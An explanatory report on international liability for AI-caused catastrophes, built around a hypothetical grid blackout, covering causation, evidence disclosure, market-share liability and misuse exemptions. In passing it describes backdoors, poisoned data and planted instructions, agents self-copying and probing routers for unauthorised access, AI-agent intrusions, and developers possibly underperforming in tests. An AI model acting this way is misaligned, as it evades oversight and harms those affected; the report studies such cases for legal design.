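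Tsalidis would make the original developer strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or any model derived from them. If the company in State A released its model in 2027 and the firm in State C modified it, the company would be liable under this rule for a foreseeable blackout in 2030 but not for one in 2033. But the bill's general rule, which has no five-year limit, also covers developers whose published weights enabled the harm. The text is unclear about which rule prevails.

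The firm in State C would share this strict liability only if it met the bill's definition of a frontier developer. A company that only adapts somebody else's model would rarely use enough computing power to qualify.

The five-year rule gives victims a defendant with money. It also makes the developer consider the risks before release, which is its last chance to control them. But the developer is then liable for changes that strangers make, so it may stop publishing weights. Companies in poorer countries that rely on free models would then lose access to new ones.

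### Could a careless company escape?

Channelling can protect a company that deserves blame. Suppose the deployer in State C ignored repeated warnings that its software could shut down the grid. If the treaty channelled every claim to the developer, the families could not sue the deployer, and the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Channelling claims to the deployer would create the reverse problem if the developer had skipped important safety tests.

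Defenders of channelling can reply that the liable company could recover its losses through contracts. Before supplying the model, the developer could require the deployer to repay any compensation it pays for accidents caused by the deployer's negligence. Victims would then need to pursue only one company, and the companies could argue about blame afterwards.

India's 2010 nuclear liability law let an operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had caused an accident, even if no contract allowed it, according to *SHANTI Act*, from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Foreign suppliers considered the risk too great. An insurance pool created in 2015 failed to reassure them, according to *Back in Play*, from the think tank CSIS. India's SHANTI Act has since removed this right, and operators can generally recover from suppliers only if their contracts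 provide for it.

India's suppliers had enough bargaining power to stay away. In AI, frontier developers are often in the stronger position, and the Future of Life Institute complains that they already use contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses. If a treaty channelled claims to deployers, few deployers could persuade a frontier developer to promise to repay them. If it channelled claims to developers instead, they could more easily get that promise from deployers, but might not recover much. A deployer worth $50 million could repay only a tiny part of a $40 billion loss.

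Tsalidis's bill would void deployers' promises to cover developers' liability under the bill. This protects small deployers from ruinous terms, but it prevents a careful developer from enforcing such a promise against a reckless deployer. The developer could still refuse to supply customers who lack adequate safeguards. A treaty could instead let developers recover money from a deployer only if it had broken clear safety terms, and only up to the limit of its insurance cover.

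## What would victims have to prove?

Under strict liability, the families in State D would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove that its model caused their losses. Victims of a nuclear accident must also prove causation, but they usually know which reactor failed. After an AI accident, the families may not know which model was involved, and the companies that could tell them are abroad.

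### Four links from model to loss

A family would have to establish four facts, and the claim would fail if any one of them were missing.

1. A particular AI system acted. The grid software may have used several models, and the electricity company may know only the name of the product it bought.
2. The system's output led to the blackout. A log may show that the software shut down a substation just before the power failed. But a storm or a faulty relay could have brought down the grid anyway.
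3. The blackout caused the loss. If a patient on a ventilator died because the hospital's backup generator didn't start, the developer will blame the generator.
4. The defendant answers for that system. The developer may reply that someone else had altered the model, or that the software was running a different company's model.

Strict liability makes the second link easier to prove. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists possible causes of a harmful output, including corrupted training data, a hidden backdoor, malicious instructions in the text the model reads, and a model that was working normally. A family that sues over negligence or a defective product may need to know which of these occurred. Under strict liability it could win without knowing, unless the treaty excused the developer for a particular cause, such as sabotage.

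Legislators can also remove some arguments about the fourth link. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026) points out that this law assumes one developer, one deployer and one user. It doesn't help a court work out whose system acted in more complicated cases.

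### Which AI did it?

The chain is hardest to trace when AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, work together. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised the connection.

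Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects an AI's action to a responsible person or company. "Thick" identification divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the AI itself. A convention that makes companies pay needs only thin identification, which is easier.

Thin identification is still difficult. Agents work in swarms, combine models from several companies and may exist for only a few minutes. They are easy to copy, and updates can replace their parts one by one. Outsiders also can't read an agent's goals from its internal workings. People who might be liable have a reason to make identification even harder, because they are protected if the agent can't be traced.

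As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. An agent would need the A-corp's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend the A-corp's money, so each of these acts would be traceable to an owner. This suits commerce better than accidents, because a command to shut down a substation would be traceable to an owner only if the substation rejected commands without a certificate. Arbel and colleagues also expect too few people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so governments would have to require them.

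The identification problem has already arisen in practice. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack within hours, but they did not know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigators connected the intrusion to the company's own models on 20 July and that it made this public the next day.

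Hugging Face had excellent records but still learned who was responsible only because the developer investigated and said so. The families in State D could not count on the developer to do the same if an admission might cost it 40 billion dollars.

### What investigators can trace

How much investigators can establish depends on the evidence they have access to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the training data and trace the behaviour to corrupted examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs and prompts, which support a medium-confidence finding. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show a harmful pattern but can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what it was given to read.

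In the blackout case, the families carry the burden of proof, even though the developer has much better evidence about its model than they do.

Much of the evidence also disappears quickly. A chip may overwrite its record of a model's internal activity between one request and the next. The full text the model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. The provider may update or retire the model before anyone examines it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record of which model version and settings produced a particular output. They found no standard procedure for obtaining evidence from a provider.

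Researchers broadly agree on what companies should save. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends keeping an agent's messages, connected systems, execution logs, reasoning text and as much of its input as possible. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), based on an agent called OpenClaw, sorts the evidence into reasoning, configuration, memory, communications and actions, and treats the reasoning text as the nearest thing to evidence of an agent's intent. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *HANSARD*, because a model's stated reasons may not match what drove its behaviour. A court would do better to rely on recorded commands and use the reasoning text only to guide further investigation.

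Sardianos and colleagues also warn that "the record is produced by the suspects". Their proposed design puts recorders outside the agents' control at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The recorders number every entry, so a deletion leaves a gap. Before the system starts, the deployer publishes a signed list of what it will record. A court could then tell whether a record had gone missing or was never made.

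Identifiers for agents are less developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique, verifiable identifiers that show which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. But *AI Identity* (2026) found that no single standard covers an agent's whole life cycle. OAuth, a common system for granting software access to accounts, works well when one party delegates to another, but not when that party delegates again. If the electricity company authorised the deployer's agent, which then delegated to a second agent, the records might not link the second agent to the company. The American standards agency NIST (2026) was still asking the public in early 2026 how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents.

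Even good records help victims only if they still exist at trial. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* gives the minimum retention period as six months. An AI convention that combined this minimum with the Vienna Convention's ten-year limit on claims would let companies delete the logs nine and a half years before the deadline for claims.

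### How sure must a court be?

Under the "but for" test, the family must show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's system. The balance of probabilities standard requires the court to find this more than 50 per cent likely. Common-law courts usually apply the two together, while some other legal systems require a higher probability.

Under this combination, every family can lose. Suppose officials estimated the 300 deaths by comparing the week of the blackout, when 1,000 people died, with a normal week, when 700 die. Without further evidence, the chance that the blackout caused any one death is 300 in 1,000, or 30 per cent. No family reaches 50 per cent, so the developer pays nothing for 300 deaths. Some families would have better evidence, such as the records of a ventilator that lost power. The rest could succeed on statistics alone only if the blackout had more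 than doubled the usual number of deaths.

Under another standard, victims would have to prove only that the defendant materially increased the risk. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted this in *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972). A worker whose employer provided no showers cycled home covered in brick dust and developed dermatitis. Doctors could say only that the lack of showers had materially increased the risk, but the court still held the employer liable. English courts have since confined this rule to narrow circumstances. In the blackout case, it could allow all 1,000 families to win, so the developer would pay for 700 deaths it did not cause.

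*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts routinely deal with complex causation in pollution and drug cases. AI agents add a less familiar difficulty. Suppose one agent shut down the grid, but two backup agents would have done so if it had not. The blackout would have happened without the first agent, so under a simple "but for" test that agent did not cause it. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this loophole "attribution laundering". They propose replaying the events without the first agent while keeping the backups inactive, as they actually were. The blackout does not happen in that replay, so the first agent counts as a cause.

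They also propose a measure of how far the harm came from the combination of agents:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all)

Here v(all) is the fall in the probability of harm when investigators remove every agent, and v(each) is the fall when they remove one agent and leave the others free to react. A ρ near 1 means that no single agent was decisive. In the backup example, v(all) is 1 and v(each) is 0 for every agent, so ρ is 1. If three agents had worked in sequence and removing any one would have prevented the blackout, v(each) would be 1 for every agent and ρ would be −2.

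If one developer is responsible for all three agents, the court can ask what would have happened without any of them. The problem is different when the agents come from several developers. A model can also respond differently to the same input, so investigators have to run each replay many times and report a range of results.

Unlike these standards, a rebuttable presumption determines who loses when evidence is missing. Normally the family has to prove its case, so a deleted log hurts them. If a missing log or a refusal to disclose triggered a presumption that the system had caused the blackout, the company would have to prove otherwise, and it would have a strong reason to keep its records.

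Such a presumption suits the first two links, where the companies hold the evidence, but it suits the third poorly, because the developer's logs could never have shown why a particular patient died. A convention could presume that the model caused the blackout and still require each family to prove its own loss on the balance of probabilities.

### How the EU's disclosure rules work

Treaty drafters could use the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, as a detailed model. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet tested it. Articles 9 and 10, in the text published by the Council of the EU, work in six steps.

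1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. On request, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from what it holds and present them in an understandable form. It can also seek evidence from the claimant.
3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules, including rules that require a logging function.
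4. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage, provided the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
5. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the court can rely on a lower standard. It presumes a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant need not explain how the AI works.
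6. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the families could use these rules against the developer. They produce the electricity company's record of an abnormal shutdown command, but the developer refuses to hand over its logs, so the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes causation, because a blackout is a typical result of defective grid software. The developer can still avoid liability by proving that lightning had already disabled the grid.

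A treaty could not simply copy these articles, because they presume a defect when a defendant refuses disclosure, and under strict liability the families would not need to prove a defect. If the developer refused disclosure, the treaty would instead have to presume that its model acted and that the model's output led to the blackout. Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have included a rebuttable presumption of causation.

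Article 9 is also limited to evidence held by the two sides in the case, and the Council of the EU's text leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the families sued the deployer, the directive would give them no right to the developer's training records or the data centre's logs.

### Evidence held in another state

Courts can already ask for help getting evidence from other countries. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, a court in State D could send a request to a central authority in State A, and a court there would question witnesses or obtain documents. But both states must have joined the convention, and State A may refuse a request it believes would harm its sovereignty or security. Many members also restrict requests for documents before trial.

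National laws on sharing evidence with foreign courts vary even more. A federal court in the United States may order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign case, so the families might obtain an American developer's records without a new treaty. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving foreign courts data stored in China unless the authorities approve.

An AI convention would need at least four additions to the EU model:

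- a duty to keep specified logs and model-version records for as long as victims can bring claims;
- an emergency order to preserve evidence, which authorities in other Parties would have to carry out within days;
- a duty on each Party to compel disclosure from companies on its territory, including those that the victims have not sued;
- a presumption against a defendant that destroys or withholds records, which the court hearing the case could apply itself.

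In the blackout case, the deployer in State C might have the prompts, the data centre in State B might have the server logs, and the developer in State A might have the model. The families could get the full record only if all three states cooperated. Even if State B did not join the treaty, the treaty could require the developer to secure a contractual right to the data centre's records before using its services. The developer could then not blame the data centre for missing logs.

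### Objections to disclosure

Developers would object that disclosure exposes trade secrets. A developer's model weights and training data may be among its most valuable assets, and a court in State D might not keep them safe. The EU directive lets courts restrict who sees confidential documents, limit attendance at hearings and release redacted versions. A treaty could go further by having an independent expert examine the model on the developer's premises and report only the findings. The families need to know whether the model issued the command, and they can learn that without receiving a copy of the model.

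National security is harder to accommodate. State A might refuse to reveal anything about a model that its armed forces also use, and governments are unlikely to join a treaty that denies them this right. State D might also refuse to reveal how its grid works, even if the developer needed those details to defend itself. If State A blocked disclosure, the developer would bear the consequences if the court presumed causation, and the families would if it did not. A fairer rule would make State A pay any compensation that the court could not properly decide because of its refusal, but governments have rarely accepted that kind of liability.

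Critics could also argue that easy presumptions encourage speculative claims. If ten large blackouts occurred in a year on grids that used the same model, and the model had caused only one, a presumption based only on its presence could make the developer pay for all ten. The EU rules reduce this risk by requiring claimants to present a plausible claim before they can obtain disclosure and, in complex cases, to show that the defect or causal link is likely. A convention limited to very serious harm would also exclude most small claims.

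Even a developer that keeps every log may be unable to rebut a presumption, because replays can give different results and so may not show what its model would have done. Drafters could therefore make the burden of proof depend on the developer's records. A developer that had kept and disclosed everything would face a presumption only if the families showed that its model was the likely cause, while one that had deleted its logs would have to prove that the model was not.

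## What if the harm cannot be traced to one developer?

In a variation on the blackout case, the grid software sends each request to whichever of four developers' models is cheapest at that moment. According to the deployer's bills, the models handled 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of its requests. One of them issued the command that shut down the grid, but any of the four could have done so, and no log records which one.

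The families can prove that an AI model caused the blackout but not whose model it was. Even for the largest developer, there is a 60 per cent chance that its model was not involved, so a claim against any one developer would fail on the balance of probabilities.

### The DES cases

American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Between 1.5 and 3 million women took it during pregnancy, and some of their daughters developed cancer at least 10 or 12 years later. Companies made the drug to the same formula, pharmacists supplied whichever brand they had in stock, and the records were usually gone by the time a daughter fell ill.

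Judith Sindell, who had a malignant tumour removed, could not identify which of about 200 companies had made the drug DES that her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court first considered *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters had fired carelessly towards a man and nobody knew whose shot hit him. Each hunter was liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that he had not caused it. The court declined to apply that rule to DES because only five companies were before it and the one responsible might not be among them.

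Instead it created market-share liability, which works in three steps.

1. The claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken.
2. The burden of proof shifts to the companies. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it made no DES until after she was born.
3. Each remaining company pays the percentage of the damages that matches its share of the market.

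A law review comment had suggested that the companies sued should together hold 75 to 80 per cent of the market, but the court did not set a figure. It reasoned that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused. A company that sold 4 per cent of the DES would pay about 4 per cent of the compensation, though not always to the women it had injured.

New York's highest court adopted its own version in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), using each company's share of the national market. Pink Sheet, a drug-industry publication, reported that the court accepted that these shares would probably not match the harm each company had caused in New York. LexPlug's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co*, a summary for law students, says that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy could not escape liability by proving that it had not made the dose that caused the injury. The New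 York rule makes companies pay for the risk they created for the public as a whole, regardless of whose product injured a particular claimant.

If the smallest of the four AI developers proved that its service was offline when the grid failed, it would owe nothing under the California rule but 10 per cent of the damages under the New York rule.

The California rule is better suited to AI. Drug makers kept no records of who took their pills, and the court did not blame them for that. AI developers can record what their models produce. The California rule gives them a good reason to do so by letting them use a reliable log to clear themselves, which the New York rule does not allow.

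### Paying in proportion to risk

Market-share liability is one form of proportional liability, under which a defendant pays a share of the loss that matches its share of the risk or the market. *Beyond Market Share Liability* (Rostron, 2004) sums up the general idea as paying x per cent of the damages for an x per cent chance of having caused the injury.

Proportional liability can also help when the developer is known but the victims are not. The blackout was 30 per cent likely to have caused any one of the 1,000 deaths that week, so the developer could pay each family 30 per cent of full compensation. It would pay the right total for the 300 deaths it caused, but the families of those 300 people would receive too little, and the other 700 families would be compensated for deaths it did not cause.

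Rostron found that some American courts had accepted this approach when a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of survival, but that courts had not yet used it for large groups exposed to a toxic substance. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that group lawsuits could provide a remedy for AI injuries that only statistics can reveal.

When products differ in how dangerous they are, Rostron would adjust market shares using test results or expert assessments. For the four AI developers, the calculation would be:

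developer's share = (its use × its failure rate) / (sum of use × failure rate for all four)

Suppose investigators give each model the same inputs thousands of times. The three most heavily used models return the shutdown command once in every 10,000 runs, and the least used returns it six times in 10,000. Weighting market share by these rates changes the developers' shares of liability from 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent to about 27, 20, 13 and 40 per cent, so the developer with the smallest market share owes the most.

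### Are AI models similar enough?

Courts have rarely used market-share liability for anything except DES, usually because they require products to be "fungible", or interchangeable. Rostron distinguishes three meanings of the word, which are that products do the same job, look the same or carry the same risk. Similar function or appearance can explain why nobody knows who made a product, but sales are a fair measure of liability only if the products carry the same risk.

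The New York Court of Appeals' *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001) involved defendants that created different risks. A friend shot Stephen Fox with a gun that nobody recovered, and Fox sued gun makers for careless marketing. A federal jury awarded Fox and his mother 4 million dollars against three companies with 0.23, 6.03 and 6.80 per cent of the national handgun market. Each company was liable only in proportion to its market share, so together they owed about 522,000 dollars, or 13 per cent of the award.

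The New York court then rejected the claim altogether. It found that the companies had owed Fox no duty of care. It also found that market share was the wrong measure, because the companies had marketed their guns in different ways and created different risks. The court added that missing evidence alone could not justify market-share liability. Under that reasoning, a lost log alone would not justify it for the families in State D either.

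Few legal scholars seem to have applied market-share liability directly to AI. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that it suits an industry where a few very large companies deploy similar algorithms and some harm may appear only years later. Lior adds that it could encourage companies to document and track their products.

The small number of companies helps claimants, who could sue almost the whole market. But two models with similar algorithms can behave differently if their training and safeguards differ. A deployer that wants the cheapest answer may find them interchangeable even if one is more likely to shut down a grid. The DES cases also differ because their evidence was lost through delay, whereas the evidence in a sudden blackout is missing because nobody recorded it.

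AI systems come closest to posing equal risk when different hosts run identical copies of one open-weight model, or when several developers train on the same corrupted data. Unadjusted shares could work in those cases. In other cases, a court would need test results to adjust the shares. Even test results would not justify dividing the loss if only one developer's model had the dangerous flaw, because the others would have contributed nothing to the risk.

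Other proposals divide liability along the supply chain instead of among rival developers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) borrows from the Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of polluted sites in the United States, and would make each company liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) considers a collective approach for medical AI.

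### How should a treaty measure each share?

The choice of measure could move billions of dollars from one developer to another, so negotiators would argue over it. The table compares four options.

| Measure | Who would pay less | Who would pay more | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Developers that give models away or bundle them with other products | Developers that charge high prices | Price says little about danger |
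| Users | Developers with a few large industrial customers | Developers of popular consumer chatbots | A national grid operator may count as one user |
| Training compute | Developers that train efficiently or adapt other companies' models | Developers of the largest models | It does not show how much anyone used the model |
| Measured capability for the harm | Developers whose models are weak or do badly in tests | Developers of the most capable models | A capable model may have better safeguards |

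Revenue and training compute are relatively easy to audit, which may appeal to negotiators, but neither is closely related to the risk of a blackout. Measured capability is more relevant, but using it could reward a developer for making its model perform badly in official tests.

The best measure of each developer's share of liability would combine how much its model is used in the affected kind of system with how often the model fails. In the blackout case, the deployer's bills show usage and repeated tests show the failure rate. The developer of a consumer chatbot with a billion users would have no share if the grid software never called the chatbot.

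A treaty could divide liability by developers' shares of revenue as a default and let any party change the division by presenting better evidence. A developer with high revenue and a safe model would then have a reason to produce its records and allow testing.

### When one developer is outside the treaty

Suppose the court uses the original shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, but the developer with the 20 per cent share is in a state that has not joined the treaty, and no court can make it pay. *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley* identifies personal jurisdiction, a court's authority over a particular defendant, as a limit on market-share liability. The treaty must specify who bears the unpaid 8 billion dollars.

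If each developer pays only its own share, the victims recover 80 per cent of their losses. If the other three cover the missing 20 per cent in proportion to their shares, the victims recover everything, and each of the three pays a quarter more than its own share.

| Developer's share of use | Payment if each pays only its own share | Payment if the others cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | $16 billion | $20 billion (50 per cent) |
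| 30 per cent | $12 billion | $15 billion (37.5 per cent) |
| 20 per cent, in a non-party state | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10 per cent | $4 billion | $5 billion (12.5 per cent) |
| Victims recover | $32 billion | $40 billion |

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that each maker of the drug DES was liable only in proportion to its market share. It rejected joint liability, under which a company with a tiny share might have had to pay the whole judgment. It also refused to increase the defendants' shares to cover absent companies, because the defendants' payments would no longer match the harm their own products had caused.

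The largest developer pays an extra 4 billion dollars only because a rival is beyond the court's reach. The chance that the command came from the largest developer's model is still 40 per cent, because a developer's absence from court is no evidence that its model was offline. The increased shares would be correct if the absent developer's model had been offline, since the command would then have come from one of the other three models and the chance would rise to 50 per cent.

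That extra cost could drive other developers away. If the developer with the 30 per cent share also moved to a non-party state, the remaining two would have to pay 32 billion and 8 billion, and the smallest developer would be paying double its own share. But a rule that leaves victims without the missing compensation gives State D less reason to join the treaty, and its citizens have no influence over where a developer is based.

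Bankruptcy creates the same gap. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) illustrates the own-share rule with a defendant that bears 20 per cent of the fault for a 100,000-dollar loss. That defendant pays 20,000 dollars, and the victim gets nothing more if the other defendant has no money. Under joint and several liability, the solvent defendant could owe the full amount.

A compromise would cap the increase, for example at 10 per cent of each developer's own share. The three developers would then pay a total of 35.2 billion dollars. A compensation fund, a scheme of shared liability among rival developers, or the victims would have to bear the remaining 4.8 billion.

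### Careful developers and free models

The dissenting judges in *Sindell* objected that a company could have to pay even when it had probably played no part in the injury. The same objection applies to each of the four AI developers. The majority replied that negligent companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim. This reply is weaker under strict liability, because all four developers may have been careful. Supporters would have to rely on the court's other argument, that producers can insure against the loss and spread its cost among their customers.

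The DES companies also faced many claims, so overpayments in some cases could balance underpayments in others. An AI convention might deal with one catastrophe in a generation. Three of the four developers would then pay billions for harm they had not caused, with no later cases to offset the overpayments.

Fixed market shares also weaken the reward for safety. The blackout had an expected cost of 40 million dollars a year, and the smallest developer's share is 4 million. If that developer could halve its model's contribution to the risk with a safeguard costing 1 million a year, the total expected loss would fall by 2 million. With a fixed 10 per cent share, the developer would save only 200,000 and would not buy the safeguard. If shares were adjusted for failure rates, it would save the full 2 million, enough to make the purchase worthwhile.

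Drafters could also reward developers that make their outputs traceable. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that an AI tool is defectively designed if people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people without being traceable. Its proposed remedies include watermarks and registered accounts. A similar rule for grid software could require every model to attach a digital signature to its commands. If three developers complied and the fatal command had no signature, it would be reasonable to presume that it came from the fourth.

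Open-weight models are harder to fit into the scheme because many copies generate no sales for the developer. Download counts are a poor substitute for sales figures, since one copy might serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Companies that host open-weight models keep billing records, and a deployer that runs its own copy can count its requests, so the main difficulty is private copies that nobody monitors.

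For harms that cannot be traced to one developer, a treaty could adapt a method that Rostron suggests for guns, which divides liability for untraceable injuries in the same proportions as for traceable ones. If open-weight models had caused 3 of 20 traced grid failures, the treaty would assign them 15 per cent of the liability for an untraced one. Twenty failures is a small sample, so regulators would also need reports of near misses.

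The treaty would still have to specify who pays that 15 per cent. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes reducing the developer's liability when someone downstream strips out a model's safeguards, and increasing the liability of deployers or users. That is fairer to the developer, but if the person who altered the model is anonymous, the victims lose the share of compensation that person owes.

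## Who pays when an AI system is misused or used in war?

Suppose someone caused the blackout in State D deliberately, by using an AI model to break into the grid's control system and switch off the power. The 300 deaths and $40 billion in losses are the same, but the developer can now blame a criminal. Whether that helps the developer depends on the treaty's exoneration clauses, which release a company from even strict liability in listed cases.

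These clauses matter more for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor mostly endangers people when it fails, whereas a general-purpose model can do harm when it works perfectly and follows a malicious user's instructions. A convention that exempted developers from liability whenever a third party intended harm would cover faulty grid software but not an AI-assisted attack on the same grid.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

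Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using AI agents with hacking software that security teams had designed to test defences, and ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Earlier that month, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October (Newsweek, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

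Developers have little control over open models after release, and a reseller hides the real customer. Developers could therefore argue that they should not pay for these attacks. Victims could reply that the attackers are just as hard for them to find, so if the developer doesn't pay, probably nobody will.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability beyond that of a typical attacker. A developer could therefore argue that the attack would have happened without its model. That argument is weaker if AI made the attack cheap enough to attempt. It may also be going out of date, since the agency followed up in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

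### How existing treaties treat war and sabotage

Article 9 of the Paris Convention frees a nuclear operator from liability for an incident "directly due to an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, or insurrection". According to the official commentary in the NEA's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), this is because such events are the responsibility of the state as a whole, but an operator remains liable for terrorism, "whatever its scale". Operators are also liable for incidents caused by natural disasters or third parties, because they can take precautions and their potential victims cannot.

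Article 9 of the Paris Convention expressly exempts nuclear operators from liability for damage caused by armed conflict, hostilities and civil war, and the Vienna Convention has the same clause. Tran wrongly reads the Paris Convention as refusing these exemptions, but is right that it has none for natural disasters and that the nuclear conventions keep operators liable for terrorist attacks.

Shipowners have broader exemptions. Under Article III of the *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (1992), an owner is not liable if it proves that the damage resulted from war or an exceptional natural event, or was "wholly caused" by a third party who intended to cause damage. An owner whose poor security helped a saboteur might therefore still be liable. The separate oil fund can compensate victims when the owner is exempt, but under the *International Convention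 for the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* (1992), the fund does not have to pay either if it proves that war caused the damage.

States wrote the *2009 Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* specifically for attacks involving aircraft, such as hijacking and sabotage. The airline is liable to people on the ground even though somebody else committed the crime. Its liability is capped at an amount that rises with the aircraft's weight, up to 700 million special drawing rights. An international fund adds up to 3 billion more, for a maximum of roughly 5 billion dollars in total. Victims can claim more from the airline only if they prove that it or its employees contributed to the attack intentionally or recklessly. An airline is presumed not to have been reckless if it shows that it set up and used a system to meet international security requirements.

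| Treaty | War | Deliberate attack by a third party | Whom the liable company can pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | Operator exempt | Operator liable | The individual who intended the damage, or anyone who agreed by contract to repay |
| 1992 oil convention | Owner exempt | Owner exempt only if the attack wholly caused the damage | Anyone liable to the owner under other law |
| 2009 aircraft convention | No separate war exemption | Airline liable up to a cap, then a fund | Anyone who committed, organised or financed the attack, and others within limits |

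The oil convention also lets a court reduce the compensation of a claimant whose own negligence contributed to the damage. The Paris Convention allows this only for gross negligence or intent, and only if national law permits it. If State D's electricity company had ignored a known security flaw, a court applying a similar rule could reduce the company's compensation. It would not reduce the bereaved families' compensation, because they had no say over the company's security.

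### Three drafting options

An AI convention could exempt the developer from liability whenever a third party deliberately caused the harm, or only if the developer's safeguards were adequate. It could also keep the developer liable and let it recover the money from the wrongdoer. The choice would affect the following three versions of the blackout differently.

- A terrorist persuades the developer's chatbot to help plan an attack on State D's substations.
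- The intelligence service of another country, State E, uses the developer's model to shut down the grid in peacetime.
- Thieves copy the model's weights from the developer's servers, remove the safeguards and attack the grid.

| Option | Terrorist with a chatbot | State E's operation | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exoneration | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays nothing | Developer pays nothing, even if its security was poor |
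| Exoneration if safeguards were adequate | Depends on how the chatbot screened dangerous requests | Depends on whether the standard expects a company to stop a foreign state | Depends on how the developer protected the weights |
| Liability with a right to recover | Developer pays and recovers almost nothing | Developer pays and must pursue a foreign government | Developer pays and recovers money only if someone finds the thieves |

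Supporters of full exoneration for developers could compare a chatbot to a chemistry textbook. Millions of people use it lawfully, and a terrorist who misuses it is the only one who decides to kill. Courts in many countries already hesitate to make one person pay for another's independent crime. A developer that had to pay for every crime committed with its chatbot might also withdraw features that honest users need.

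But a chatbot's developer, unlike a textbook's publisher, can train its product to refuse dangerous requests, and can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. If misuse always freed the developer from liability, it would have less reason to pay for these precautions. The families could sue only the terrorist, who might be dead or have no money.

**Exoneration for adequate safeguards.** This option rewards precautions and spares a company that could have done no more. But when good safeguards fail, victims receive nothing from the developer. It also revives much of the dispute over fault that strict liability avoids, although the developer would have to prove that it was careful. A court in State D would need to decide how many dangerous requests a chatbot can let through before its safeguards count as inadequate.

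The oil convention's phrase "wholly caused" would be ambiguous for AI. One court could hold that the chatbot's advice was part of the cause, so the developer must pay, while another could hold that the terrorist's decision was the only cause that mattered. Drafters would have to specify whether a model's help counts as a contribution when the model was working as designed.

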